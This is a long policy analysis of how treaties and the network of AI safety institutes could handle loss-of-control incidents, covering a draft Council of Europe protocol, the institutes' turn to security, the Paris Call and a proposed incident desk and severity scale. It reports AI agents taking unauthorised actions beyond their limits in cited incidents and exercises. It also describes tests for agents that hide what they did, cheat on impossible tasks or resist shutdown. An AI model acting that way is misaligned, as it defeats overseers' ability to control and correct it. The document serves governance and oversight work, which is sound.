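| Scope | Covers highly capable AI systems at every stage, including unreleased models and those a developer uses internally | Conflict with the research exclusion |
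| Reporting | Developers and victims report significant unauthorised actions within 24 hours of detecting them, to a national office and the international body | Partial conflict: states may now choose voluntary measures for companies |
| Contact points | Each state runs an office that others can reach at any hour | No conflict |
| Verification | The body can obtain logs, question staff and test the model | New power; conflict where a state invokes national security |
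| Declaration | The head of the body declares an emergency if the responsible people can't stop a system in time, or if serious effects are spreading abroad | No conflict, but the Conference can only make recommendations, so states would need a new organ |
| Containment | Each state gives an authority the power to order developers and cloud companies to isolate or stop a system | No conflict; the convention leaves the choice of measures to states |
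| Military and intelligence systems | The same duties apply to armed forces and security services | Conflict with the defence and security exclusions |
| Technical annex | Changes to thresholds bind every party that does not object by a deadline | Conflict with the convention's amendment rule, unless the protocol sets its own |
| Review | Independent experts publish an account of every declared emergency, including the body's own mistakes | No conflict |

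Most of these conflicts are manageable. Under Article 22, nothing in the convention prevents a party from granting wider protection, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report extends this to future binding international instruments. States that ratified a protocol could agree that the research exclusion did not apply under the protocol, while other parties kept the exclusion. The security exclusion is also optional, since a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to security activities but may do so.

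The defence exclusion is harder to remove. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit. A Council of Europe protocol could therefore cover a commercial model that an army also uses, but probably not one built for the army. If governments run more of their advanced AI projects through defence ministries, the protocol would cover less of the risk.

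The drafters should also leave out the convention's federal clause, which lets a federal state reserve the right to accept only obligations consistent with its division of powers. Where its constituent states have jurisdiction, the federal government then only has to inform those states of the rules and recommend that they follow them. The US federal government could probably regulate AI developers itself under its power over interstate commerce, but California currently has the most relevant American law, and the clause would invite a long argument over which level of government was responsible.

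With articles like these, a new body could receive reports, verify some of them, declare emergencies and answer for its conduct. It could coordinate the response only as far as national authorities cooperated, and it couldn't act as provider of last resort for containment, since others would still control the machines. States would probably accept contact points and some form of reporting long before they accepted outside access to models. A protocol with only contact points and reporting would still have helped with the Medicare breach if the United States had ratified it.

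### Starting from a new text

Two proposals would avoid the convention's exclusions by creating a new agreement. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. They gave priority to a protocol on public safety and security, which they wanted states to adopt with the convention or soon after. They focused on weaponisation and loss of control, which they saw as the clearest global dangers. Their list of possible protocols also includes military AI, which the Council of Europe could not take up.

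The safety protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would sort AI systems by risk. States would need no common rules for low-risk systems, and would license higher-risk systems under shared safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory could build very high-risk systems. Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. To run the protocol, they suggested a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, the laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes, using existing bodies where possible.

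The protocol would amount to a central AI agency. It would be far better equipped than the Conference of the Parties to take responsibility for the risk, but it would face the same objections as a central agency, above all the time states would need to negotiate it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states begin and extend the rules to everyone later. They presented their recommendations as preliminary, and their next steps included drafting a model text and testing it against different scenarios, so the proposal is at a much earlier stage than a treaty with 21 signatories.

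*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty's duties would start at a threshold of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

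The conditional treaty covers the stage that the Council of Europe's research exclusion leaves out. A compute threshold is also easier to apply than any definition of loss of control, because someone can check it before anything has gone wrong. But the right number is hard to choose. According to Scholefield and colleagues, proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ operations, the strictest, to 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times higher. The EU's AI Act uses the higher figure to identify models with systemic risk. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler, cited in the review, think regulators should revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would be impossible under the Council of Europe's amendment procedure.

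The power to pause would rest on weak evidence. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing AI models is an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, also cited in the review, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. A developer ordered to stop would make this argument. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to prove that a model is safe, so unclear evidence would count against the developer, but this would make the treaty much harder for developers' home governments to accept.

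A protocol to the existing convention could combine the two ideas. It could use compute to decide which developers have to prepare, keep logs and run a contact point, and use incidents to decide when they must report. At first, it could leave out the power to order a pause. That would drop the most forceful part of the conditional treaty, but the evidence is not yet good enough to support such an order.

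### Is a human rights treaty the right home?

A critic could fairly say that catastrophic risk does not belong in this convention. The drafters confined it to the Council of Europe's mandate and, according to the explanatory report, did not mean to regulate AI technologies as such. Applying a human rights treaty means asking whose rights someone has interfered with, and the Council of Europe has long experience of that. It has no laboratory for the questions engineers would ask about an escaped AI agent, such as what it can reach and whether copies of it exist. The protocol would also have a political drawback, because a government that wanted only the safety rules might have to accept the whole human rights treaty to get them.

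The reply begins with the right to life, which the European Court of Human Rights has held for years requires states to protect people from dangerous activities, including those of private parties. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court ruled that Turkey had violated this right by failing to act on a known risk. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed 39 people two years after experts warned the authorities about the gas. Critics would say something similar of a government that ignored reports of near misses with AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more broadly that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

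The convention's history also supports the reply. Its preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health. The negotiators drew on the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The Oviedo Convention, to which states attached the cloning ban, is also a human rights treaty.

I find this convincing on the subject matter. A disaster that kills thousands is plainly a human rights problem, and nothing prevents a human rights organisation from adopting technical rules. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which the United States has joined, has a network of contact points that parties staff day and night. But it would be a poor parent treaty for a loss-of-control protocol because it deals with intentional crimes.

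The reply doesn't address the point about expertise. The Council of Europe could hold the treaty, keep the list of contact points and convene the parties, but somebody else would have to read the logs and test the models. The Conference of the Parties can propose ways to bring in outside experts, and a protocol could go further by naming a technical body to do this work. The AI safety institutes are the obvious choice because they already have the relevant staff and some access to models, if their governments will let them share what they find.

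## The AI safety institutes' turn toward national security in 2025

The AI safety institutes grew out of the summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which focused mainly on the misuse of frontier AI and loss of control. The UK and the United States each announced an institute there so that they could test the most advanced models themselves, according to TIME. National security was part of the plan from the start. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, supported joint testing of new models against "national security, safety and societal risks" (UK government, 2023).

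The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society such as bias and damage to democracy, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators and replicating autonomously. Ministers hoped the evaluations would give early warning of the worst risks. They also considered a way for academics and the public to report harms. But the institute was not a regulator and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It could help a risk owner with reports and verification, but ministers did not intend it to be a risk owner itself.

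By the Seoul summit of May 2024, Japan and Singapore had also founded institutes, and the EU had a safety unit in its new AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU announced their ambition to form a network. They listed possible joint steps, including sharing information about models and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

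The network that met in San Francisco that November had slightly different members from the group that had signed in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the founders, and that the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the last founding member. The ten founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China was not a member, although it had attended the Bletchley summit.

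In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Even before any institute had changed its name, they left out incident monitoring, the part of the Seoul plan closest to a risk owner's work.

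The Network's early work was mostly about method. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, as described in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. At the same meeting, the US institute, which chaired the Network, announced a separate national taskforce. The taskforce brought in experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency to test models for national security risks. The American institute was thus already moving towards security work under President Biden, more than six months before the word "safety" was removed from its name.

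### Three new names

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI safety institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities that staff "have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

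The institute's 2023 evaluation list included biased outputs, but Kyle now left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. Kyle still recognised loss of control as a risk. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Kyle, 2025). He described these as future risks, seventeen months before agents broke into Hugging Face.

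The American change went further, at least on paper. In May 2024, NIST published a strategic vision for the US institute based on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He presented this as a victory for innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

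Most of CAISI's tasks are about security. It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce also wants it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The list does not mention loss of control. The duty to resist foreign regulation makes CAISI an awkward partner for any international body that would depend on its cooperation.

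Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. The list of tasks fits that view, but the testing changed less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with CAISI who said it continued to test frontier models as it had since the Biden administration. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

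The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This second renaming seems to have changed only the wording.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them, but they now concentrate on how to measure what advanced AI can do. The stated purpose narrowed more than the work did, because the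 members' first joint test had also been about method.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had agreed by early 2026 that evaluators should set clear objectives, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, estimate uncertainty, and allow for differences between languages and cultures. Members and companies had not settled how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, or what to publish when openness could help someone copy a dangerous capability. They also disagreed on whether evaluations should always start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured trait could lead to real harm. A risk owner would need answers to all these open questions because it has to decide which results matter and who may see them.

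### Which members cover loss of control

Uuk and colleagues report in their 2026 review that the mandate of South Korea's institute includes loss of control, whereas the US centre concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They base both descriptions on documents from 2025. The table adds the UK and the EU and updates the US entry.

| Member | Is loss of control in its remit? | Basis |
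|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Government document of 2025, cited by Uuk and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | Yes, though ministers treated it in 2025 mainly as a future risk | Evaluation areas of 2023; Kyle's statement and letter |
| European Union | Yes, as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess if they sign the Code of Practice | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| United States | Not in the task list of 2025, but the centre has worked on it since | Lutnick's statement; guidance on control incidents, October 2026 |

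The American entry changed because the centre helped write the October guidance on control incidents. The guidance sets out ten practices covering incidents during training and evaluation, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It recommends that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm containment before agents resume work, and notify the government.

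This work grew out of cybersecurity. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to include AI in the standards and technical kits that incident response teams use (Raunak and Cihon 2026, NIST slides). So an office with no mandate to work on loss of control helped write the most usable official description of a loss-of-control incident so far.

The Network's shared documents are of little use for understanding the other six members. Loss of control is not among the four priorities of 2024 or the points of consensus from San Diego, so a common remit would have to start from each institute's domestic mandate.

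### Whether security work crowds out loss of control

Critics of the security framing think it draws attention to hostile people and away from other harms AI might cause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the framing overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the British institute's defence partnership, which it saw as a sign of growing government interest in using frontier AI for defence.

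Both complaints are serious, but neither is about loss of control. In the UK, the shift most clearly hurt work on bias. A security institute still has good reason to care about a model that evades monitoring, whoever or whatever caused it.

The word "demonstrable" in the American task list is more worrying. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a model gives useful advice on pathogens, but loss of control is much harder to demonstrate safely. Uuk and colleagues warn that the evidence for loss of control may look weaker than the evidence for risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable, and they advise regulators not to apply one standard of evidence to every risk. If CAISSI tests only for risks that someone has already demonstrated, it will tend not to test for loss of control until after the first accident. Its guidance came three months after the Hugging Face incident,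 which fits this concern, although the White House had asked for work on incident response a year before the incident.

The incidents of 2026 also suggest that security testing can produce evidence about loss of control. Both the Hugging Face attack and the British institute's incident in July began in hacking exercises. Such tests give an agent tools, a difficult goal and a boundary to get around, so they are a likely place for it to exceed its authority.

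Evaluators who record only whether an agent completed its task will miss mistakes it made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in the process, which only someone who reads every step would notice. The Network's members recommend reading transcripts this way as a quality check. An explicit remit would make it part of the test's purpose, which would probably matter more than having the word "security" in an institute's name.

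### Money and influence

Supporters of the security framing expect it to bring money, classified knowledge and political attention. The claim about money is weak. The British institute and the American centre both have a security remit, but the British institute has roughly six to eight times as much funding, according to Transformer and the Associated Press. In 2023, well before the renaming, the UK government already claimed to have invested more in this work than any other nation.

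Access to secrets is a better argument. British ministers wrote in 2023 that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such access would also be useful for loss of control, since an investigator needs to know what a model does when its safeguards fail.

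Security credentials may also have helped the British institute gain influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its technology chief advises the prime minister on AI, and the government appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as the institute's interim director. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 documentation for leading models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from the American centre.

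CAISI benefited much less from political attention. The White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months. CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Senior officials had concluded that frontier AI was a national security matter, so they made the decisions themselves. A national security memo in June named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

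### Secrecy and the states outside

The critics' strongest evidence concerns the sharing of findings. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Analysts told Hindustan Times that CAISI had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, a change some people hope will bring it more prominence and funding. CAISI can still publish advice to companies, as the October guidance shows, but such advice would tell another country's institute little about a particular model.

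Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, and the Network had recognised this problem before the American order. There are also technical ways to reduce the problem, and in March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But a ban on public reports covers harmless results as well as dangerous ones.

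The British record is better, although the government now promises to share with a different set of countries. In 2023, ministers promised to share test results, when safe, with other countries where companies would deploy the models. In 2025, Kyle promised to share the research with "our allies". Even allies cannot count on access, as the American block on the UK institute's early access to models showed. A country that is neither an ally nor a Network member could have millions of people using a model without being promised a warning about it.

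The new American tasks make it harder to admit China to the Network. Chinese officials would be joining a technical group in which one member must find hidden malicious behaviour in its adversaries' systems and secure its own country's dominance of standards. Security framing did not cause China's exclusion, however, since China was already outside the Network in 2024. The original membership was not simply a list of allies either, since Germany and Italy belong to NATO but have no seats of their own.

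The loss of information sharing harms a risk owner more than the shift in subject matter does. An institute can find loss of control while testing for cyberattacks, but other countries can act on the finding only if the institute's government lets it tell them. The American guidance asks developers to notify the US government of a control incident, but neither it nor the Network's founding priorities require anyone to pass the report on to the other nine members.

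## An explicit loss-of-control remit for the network of AI safety institutes

The Network's ten members could agree new terms of reference in which they promise to pass such reports to one another, without needing a treaty or a vote in any parliament. The value of that promise would depend on what the institutes can already do together and what their governments let them share.

### Joint tests and a first guide

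The Network has no treaty and no standing secretariat. The UK coordinates it, and members work by consensus because the 2024 mission statement sets out no voting procedure. One or two institutes usually lead a piece of work and others join. This arrangement suits research, but nobody can make a reluctant member take part.

After the test of Llama 3.1 in 2024, the members ran two more joint tests in 2025. Singapore's institute led one, which covered two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Evaluators tested them in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to bypass their safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI judge both graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and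 the AI judge's reliability also varied by language.

The other joint test of 2025 was more relevant to loss of control because it involved agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they focused on problems of method rather than on how particular models performed. They have not yet run a joint test designed to measure loss of control.

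In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for third-party evaluators and builds on an American guide, NIST AI 800-2. It explains how to set a test's objectives, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, keep logs, and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, or adjusting features such as prompts and tools until a model performs as well as the test requires.

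Elicitation is the right method for finding out whether a model can break into a server. Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked, and a test that elicits bad behaviour is poor evidence of how often it would otherwise happen. The members plan to work on agents next and could address these tendencies then. But they took about twenty months from the Network's first meeting to finish a guide on less contentious subjects.

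### What the Paris Call asks of the Network

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 names the Network once. The official text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments. Under the first, policy makers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will focus on dangerous misuse and on risks from autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They "recognize the role" that existing networks, including the Network, "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

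The signatories gave the Network no task, deadline or money. ABC Color, reporting on a communiqué from the French presidency, wrote that the framework would make use of the Network's work. That is probably the intention, but the text is less firm.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. They did not say who would run the repository. The Network would be a sensible host because its members have already agreed on how to report their methods.

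In the commitment on early warning, the signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to cover near misses. They left open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would do. An incident desk at the Network would be one such mechanism, but the commitment does not mention the Network.

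The developers that signed, including OpenAI, made the most concrete promise, which was to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out this stage, which is when both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach happened.

Governments have published different lists of the first signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* list the same six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch ministry's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The leaders of these same nine countries took part in the meeting, so the ministry may have counted participants as signatories. The three could also have signed late,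 since the text remained open, although Stanciuc still counted six signatories on the evening of 10 November.

Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, are on the shorter list, and four are on the longer one. Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States are on neither. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but his country did not sign. According to Al Bayan, the EU had no official representative there. The EU's absence matters because its AI Office has more legal power over developers than any other member of the Network. Google and Meta did not sign either. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, but these totals do not show whether any of the six missing members had joined.

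CeSIA is right that the Call lacks teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so no company has agreed to stop at a particular point. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that there are no sanctions or binding deadlines, and no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. The signatories also did not work out how to stop a system running on many servers at once. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also found no timetable in the French communiqué.

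Macron argued in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. Losing that access would be a strong sanction if large markets adopted the requirement. But a regulator could not easily enforce principles under which developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate", so governments would first have to turn them into rules.

### A draft remit

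An explicit remit would have to be more specific than the Paris Call. The table lists five draft clauses, with an estimate of whether the members could adopt each one by changing the Network's terms of reference.

| Item | Draft clause | Are new terms of reference enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Members run a common set of loss-of-control tests on frontier agents and give one another the results | Yes for public models; for unreleased ones, the developer must agree or national law must require access |
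| Severity scale | Members rate every incident on the same four-level scale | Yes, unless a country wants legal duties to depend on the rating |
| Incident desk | A desk accepts reports from institutes, developers and victims at any hour | Yes for voluntary reports; a duty on companies needs national law |
| Alert rule | A member that learns of an incident at level 3 or 4 alerts all the others within 24 hours | Yes for a bare warning; confidential or classified details need consent, a formal agreement or a change in the law |
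| Duty officer | A named official on call can send an alert without asking the members first | Yes, if each ministry authorises this beforehand; power over companies needs national law |

The shared tests should give an agent a difficult task, useful tools and a clear limit on what it may do. Some of the tasks should be impossible, as many were in OpenAI's tests, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly has the most reason to cheat. Evaluators would count how often the agent exceeded its limits, hid what it had done or resisted being shut down. Singapore's institute supports this general approach in its advice on testing whole AI systems, which recommends realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result.

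Pooling would make the results much more precise. In the British exercise of July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 4.5 to 14.5 per cent. If ten institutes each ran the same test 122 times and found the same share, the interval would shrink to about 7 to 10 per cent. That could allow them to notice that a new model is worse than the last one when a single institute would miss it. However, the extra runs would not make the test more realistic or correct it if it measures the wrong thing.

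France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. For the shared tests, members could agree to inspect more closely and ask the developer for stronger safeguards when a rate exceeds a set level. The evidence is too weak to justify stronger measures.

A severity scale for an incident desk has to work while an event is still going on, so it should depend on how far the system got and not on the cost of the damage. Four levels would probably do:

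1. The system tried to exceed its authority and a safeguard stopped it.
2. It succeeded, but the effects stayed inside its operator's own systems.
3. It affected someone else's systems.
4. The responsible people cannot stop it in the time available, or serious effects are spreading to other countries.

The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the British exercise would all have been at level 3. These events differ greatly in size, so the desk should also record the number of agents and how long they were active. Level 4 uses the same emergency threshold suggested in the discussion of definitions.

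Nuclear regulators have used a comparable scale since 1990, when experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew up the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It has seven levels and began without a treaty. Officials can also use it to rate near misses, in which layers of protection failed but no radiation escaped.

The incident desk would not need a headquarters. Three members of the Network could each cover eight hours of the day, with one institute in Asia or Australia, one in Europe or Africa, and one in North America. Victims such as Hugging Face could contact the desk directly, and its staff would compare reports from different countries to find patterns.

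### How much an alert could contain

The alert rule is the most useful clause and the one most likely to conflict with national law. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality arrangement, but it is doubtful whether the British institute would qualify, since it is not a regulator. Institutes that test models under voluntary agreements also have to respect the confidentiality they promised the developer, or they will lose access.

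A bare warning would avoid most of these problems. It could state that an incident has occurred, its level, what kind of system was involved, whether anyone has contained it, and which signs other countries should look for. Cybersecurity teams already share warnings this way, labelling each message under the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary system of colours that show how far the recipient may pass it on. Canada's institute has proposed a similar compromise for test results, in which evaluators would be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold details such as datasets on dangerous weapons or new ways to defeat safeguards.

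If OpenAI had told the desk about the Medicare breach the day after documenting it, Australia's AI Safety Institute would have heard by 14 August, five weeks earlier than it did. This first step is the weakest, because the terms of reference cannot oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. A developer's home state would have to require it to report, and also authorise the state's own institute to forward a basic set of facts.

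The duty officer is meant to prevent delay at the second step. An institute that has to ask its minister before every alert may lose a day or more, and requiring all ten members to approve the wording would be worse. Each ministry should agree in advance on what the officer may send. The officer could also give an incident a provisional rating, which members could dispute afterwards. This resembles the WHO Director-General's power to decide without a committee's consent, except that a Network alert would create no duties for anyone.

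### Governments that can say no

Each institute belongs to its government, which can order it to stay silent. The White House has already stopped the American centre, the member closest to most frontier developers, from publishing its model assessments. Adding loss of control to the network's terms of reference would not override such an order. Other members have reservations too. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

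This is the best argument against relying on the Network, and better drafting can only partly answer it. If victims and developers can report directly to a desk staffed by several institutes, no single government controls all the information. A written 24-hour rule would also make silence a breach, which other members could point out once the facts emerged. Neither measure would help if only one government knew about a dangerous model.

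Consensus is a smaller problem than it looks. Members need it to adopt the remit, so any one of them could insist on weaker text or block adoption. Once the remit is adopted, they could limit the veto to changes in the terms of reference and let any member send an alert or start a shared test. If the United States refused the whole remit, the others could adopt it among themselves as a joint project, like the tests the leading institutes run together. They would lack the most important reports but have a working desk that the American centre could join later.

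China's absence is harder to solve. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) offers a way to think about it, although the paper concerns standards and predates the Network's first meeting. It compares three groups that could set safety standards with the institutes' help, and rates each on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise. The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.

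| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, mostly the Network's members | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for incident response and recovery |
| A global body, based on the AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

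The groups can work in parallel, with the institutes keeping the standards consistent. Under a loss-of-control remit, the Network would write the tests and the severity scale, because a small group with the right staff can revise them quickly. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, which is far too slow for tests of AI agents. Incident response is the example given for the group that includes China. It suits that group because an agent that escapes in one member country may well reach machines in another, and each country would want to know that the other had not sent it.

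Politics is making cooperation with China harder. On 15 November 2026, six of the Network's members (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) joined four other countries in a US-led pact to keep AI technology and its supply chains out of hostile hands. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes the pact as widely seen as an attempt to build a bloc without China, though it quotes a source who cautioned against reading too much into it. These six would find it hard to share detailed tests of hacking ability with Beijing. The severity scale and the desk's contact details reveal no such information, so the Network could publish them and accept reports from any country. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would be a good occasion to offer the scale and contact details, since China is a G20 member and Prime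 Minister Andy Burnham wants AI high on the agenda.

### Evaluators in an emergency

An evaluator's habits can be wrong for an emergency. Good testing may take weeks, because evaluators have to define the question, repeat the run, check the logs and state the uncertainty. During an incident, someone has to decide within hours on partial information and accept that the decision may prove wrong. Emergency managers also need practice in dealing with ministers, lawyers and angry victims, which is work few researchers joined an institute to do.

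The British institute's own accident in July is mixed evidence. Its staff reacted within an hour of noticing the problem, much faster than OpenAI did that month. But its agents had already acted outside the exercise, so an institute can cause the kind of incident the desk is supposed to handle. The terms of reference should say that no institute rates its own incident.

It would be sensible to leave most of the emergency work to national cybersecurity teams, which already have staff on call and authority at home. The Paris signatories similarly wrote that alert systems should build on existing arrangements for incident response. The institutes would help these teams read an agent's transcripts, guess what it will try next and test whether a fix works, since the teams usually lack these skills. This division would also make the duty officer's job realistic, since the officer would only have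 to pass on warnings and find the right expert.

Speed is the Network's main advantage over a treaty body. Its members could adopt most of this remit at one meeting, whereas a protocol to the Council of Europe's convention would probably open for signature in 2029 at the earliest. But the members took twenty months to produce their first guide, so they probably would not act that quickly without pressure from ministers. Their technical skill is less in doubt, because the institutes already test unreleased models and read transcripts, which takes expertise that a treaty cannot replace.

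### Functions the Network could and could not perform

Under the draft remit, the Network could receive reports at any hour, but companies not covered by a national reporting law could still choose not to report. Verification would be its strongest function. Its members could reproduce an agent's behaviour, compare logs and send several governments the same technical assessment, if the developer cooperated or the law required access. A single institute's finding might look partisan, so at least two should sign each assessment.

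The duty officer could rate an incident at level 4, but the rating would legally be a warning, not a declaration of emergency, and governments could ignore it. Countries could still give it legal force at home, for instance by requiring cloud companies to preserve logs or suspend certain agents whenever the Network issued a level 4 alert. The Network could coordinate its members' technical response, but it could not direct police, power companies or armed forces, and it has no standing to organise help for countries outside the group.

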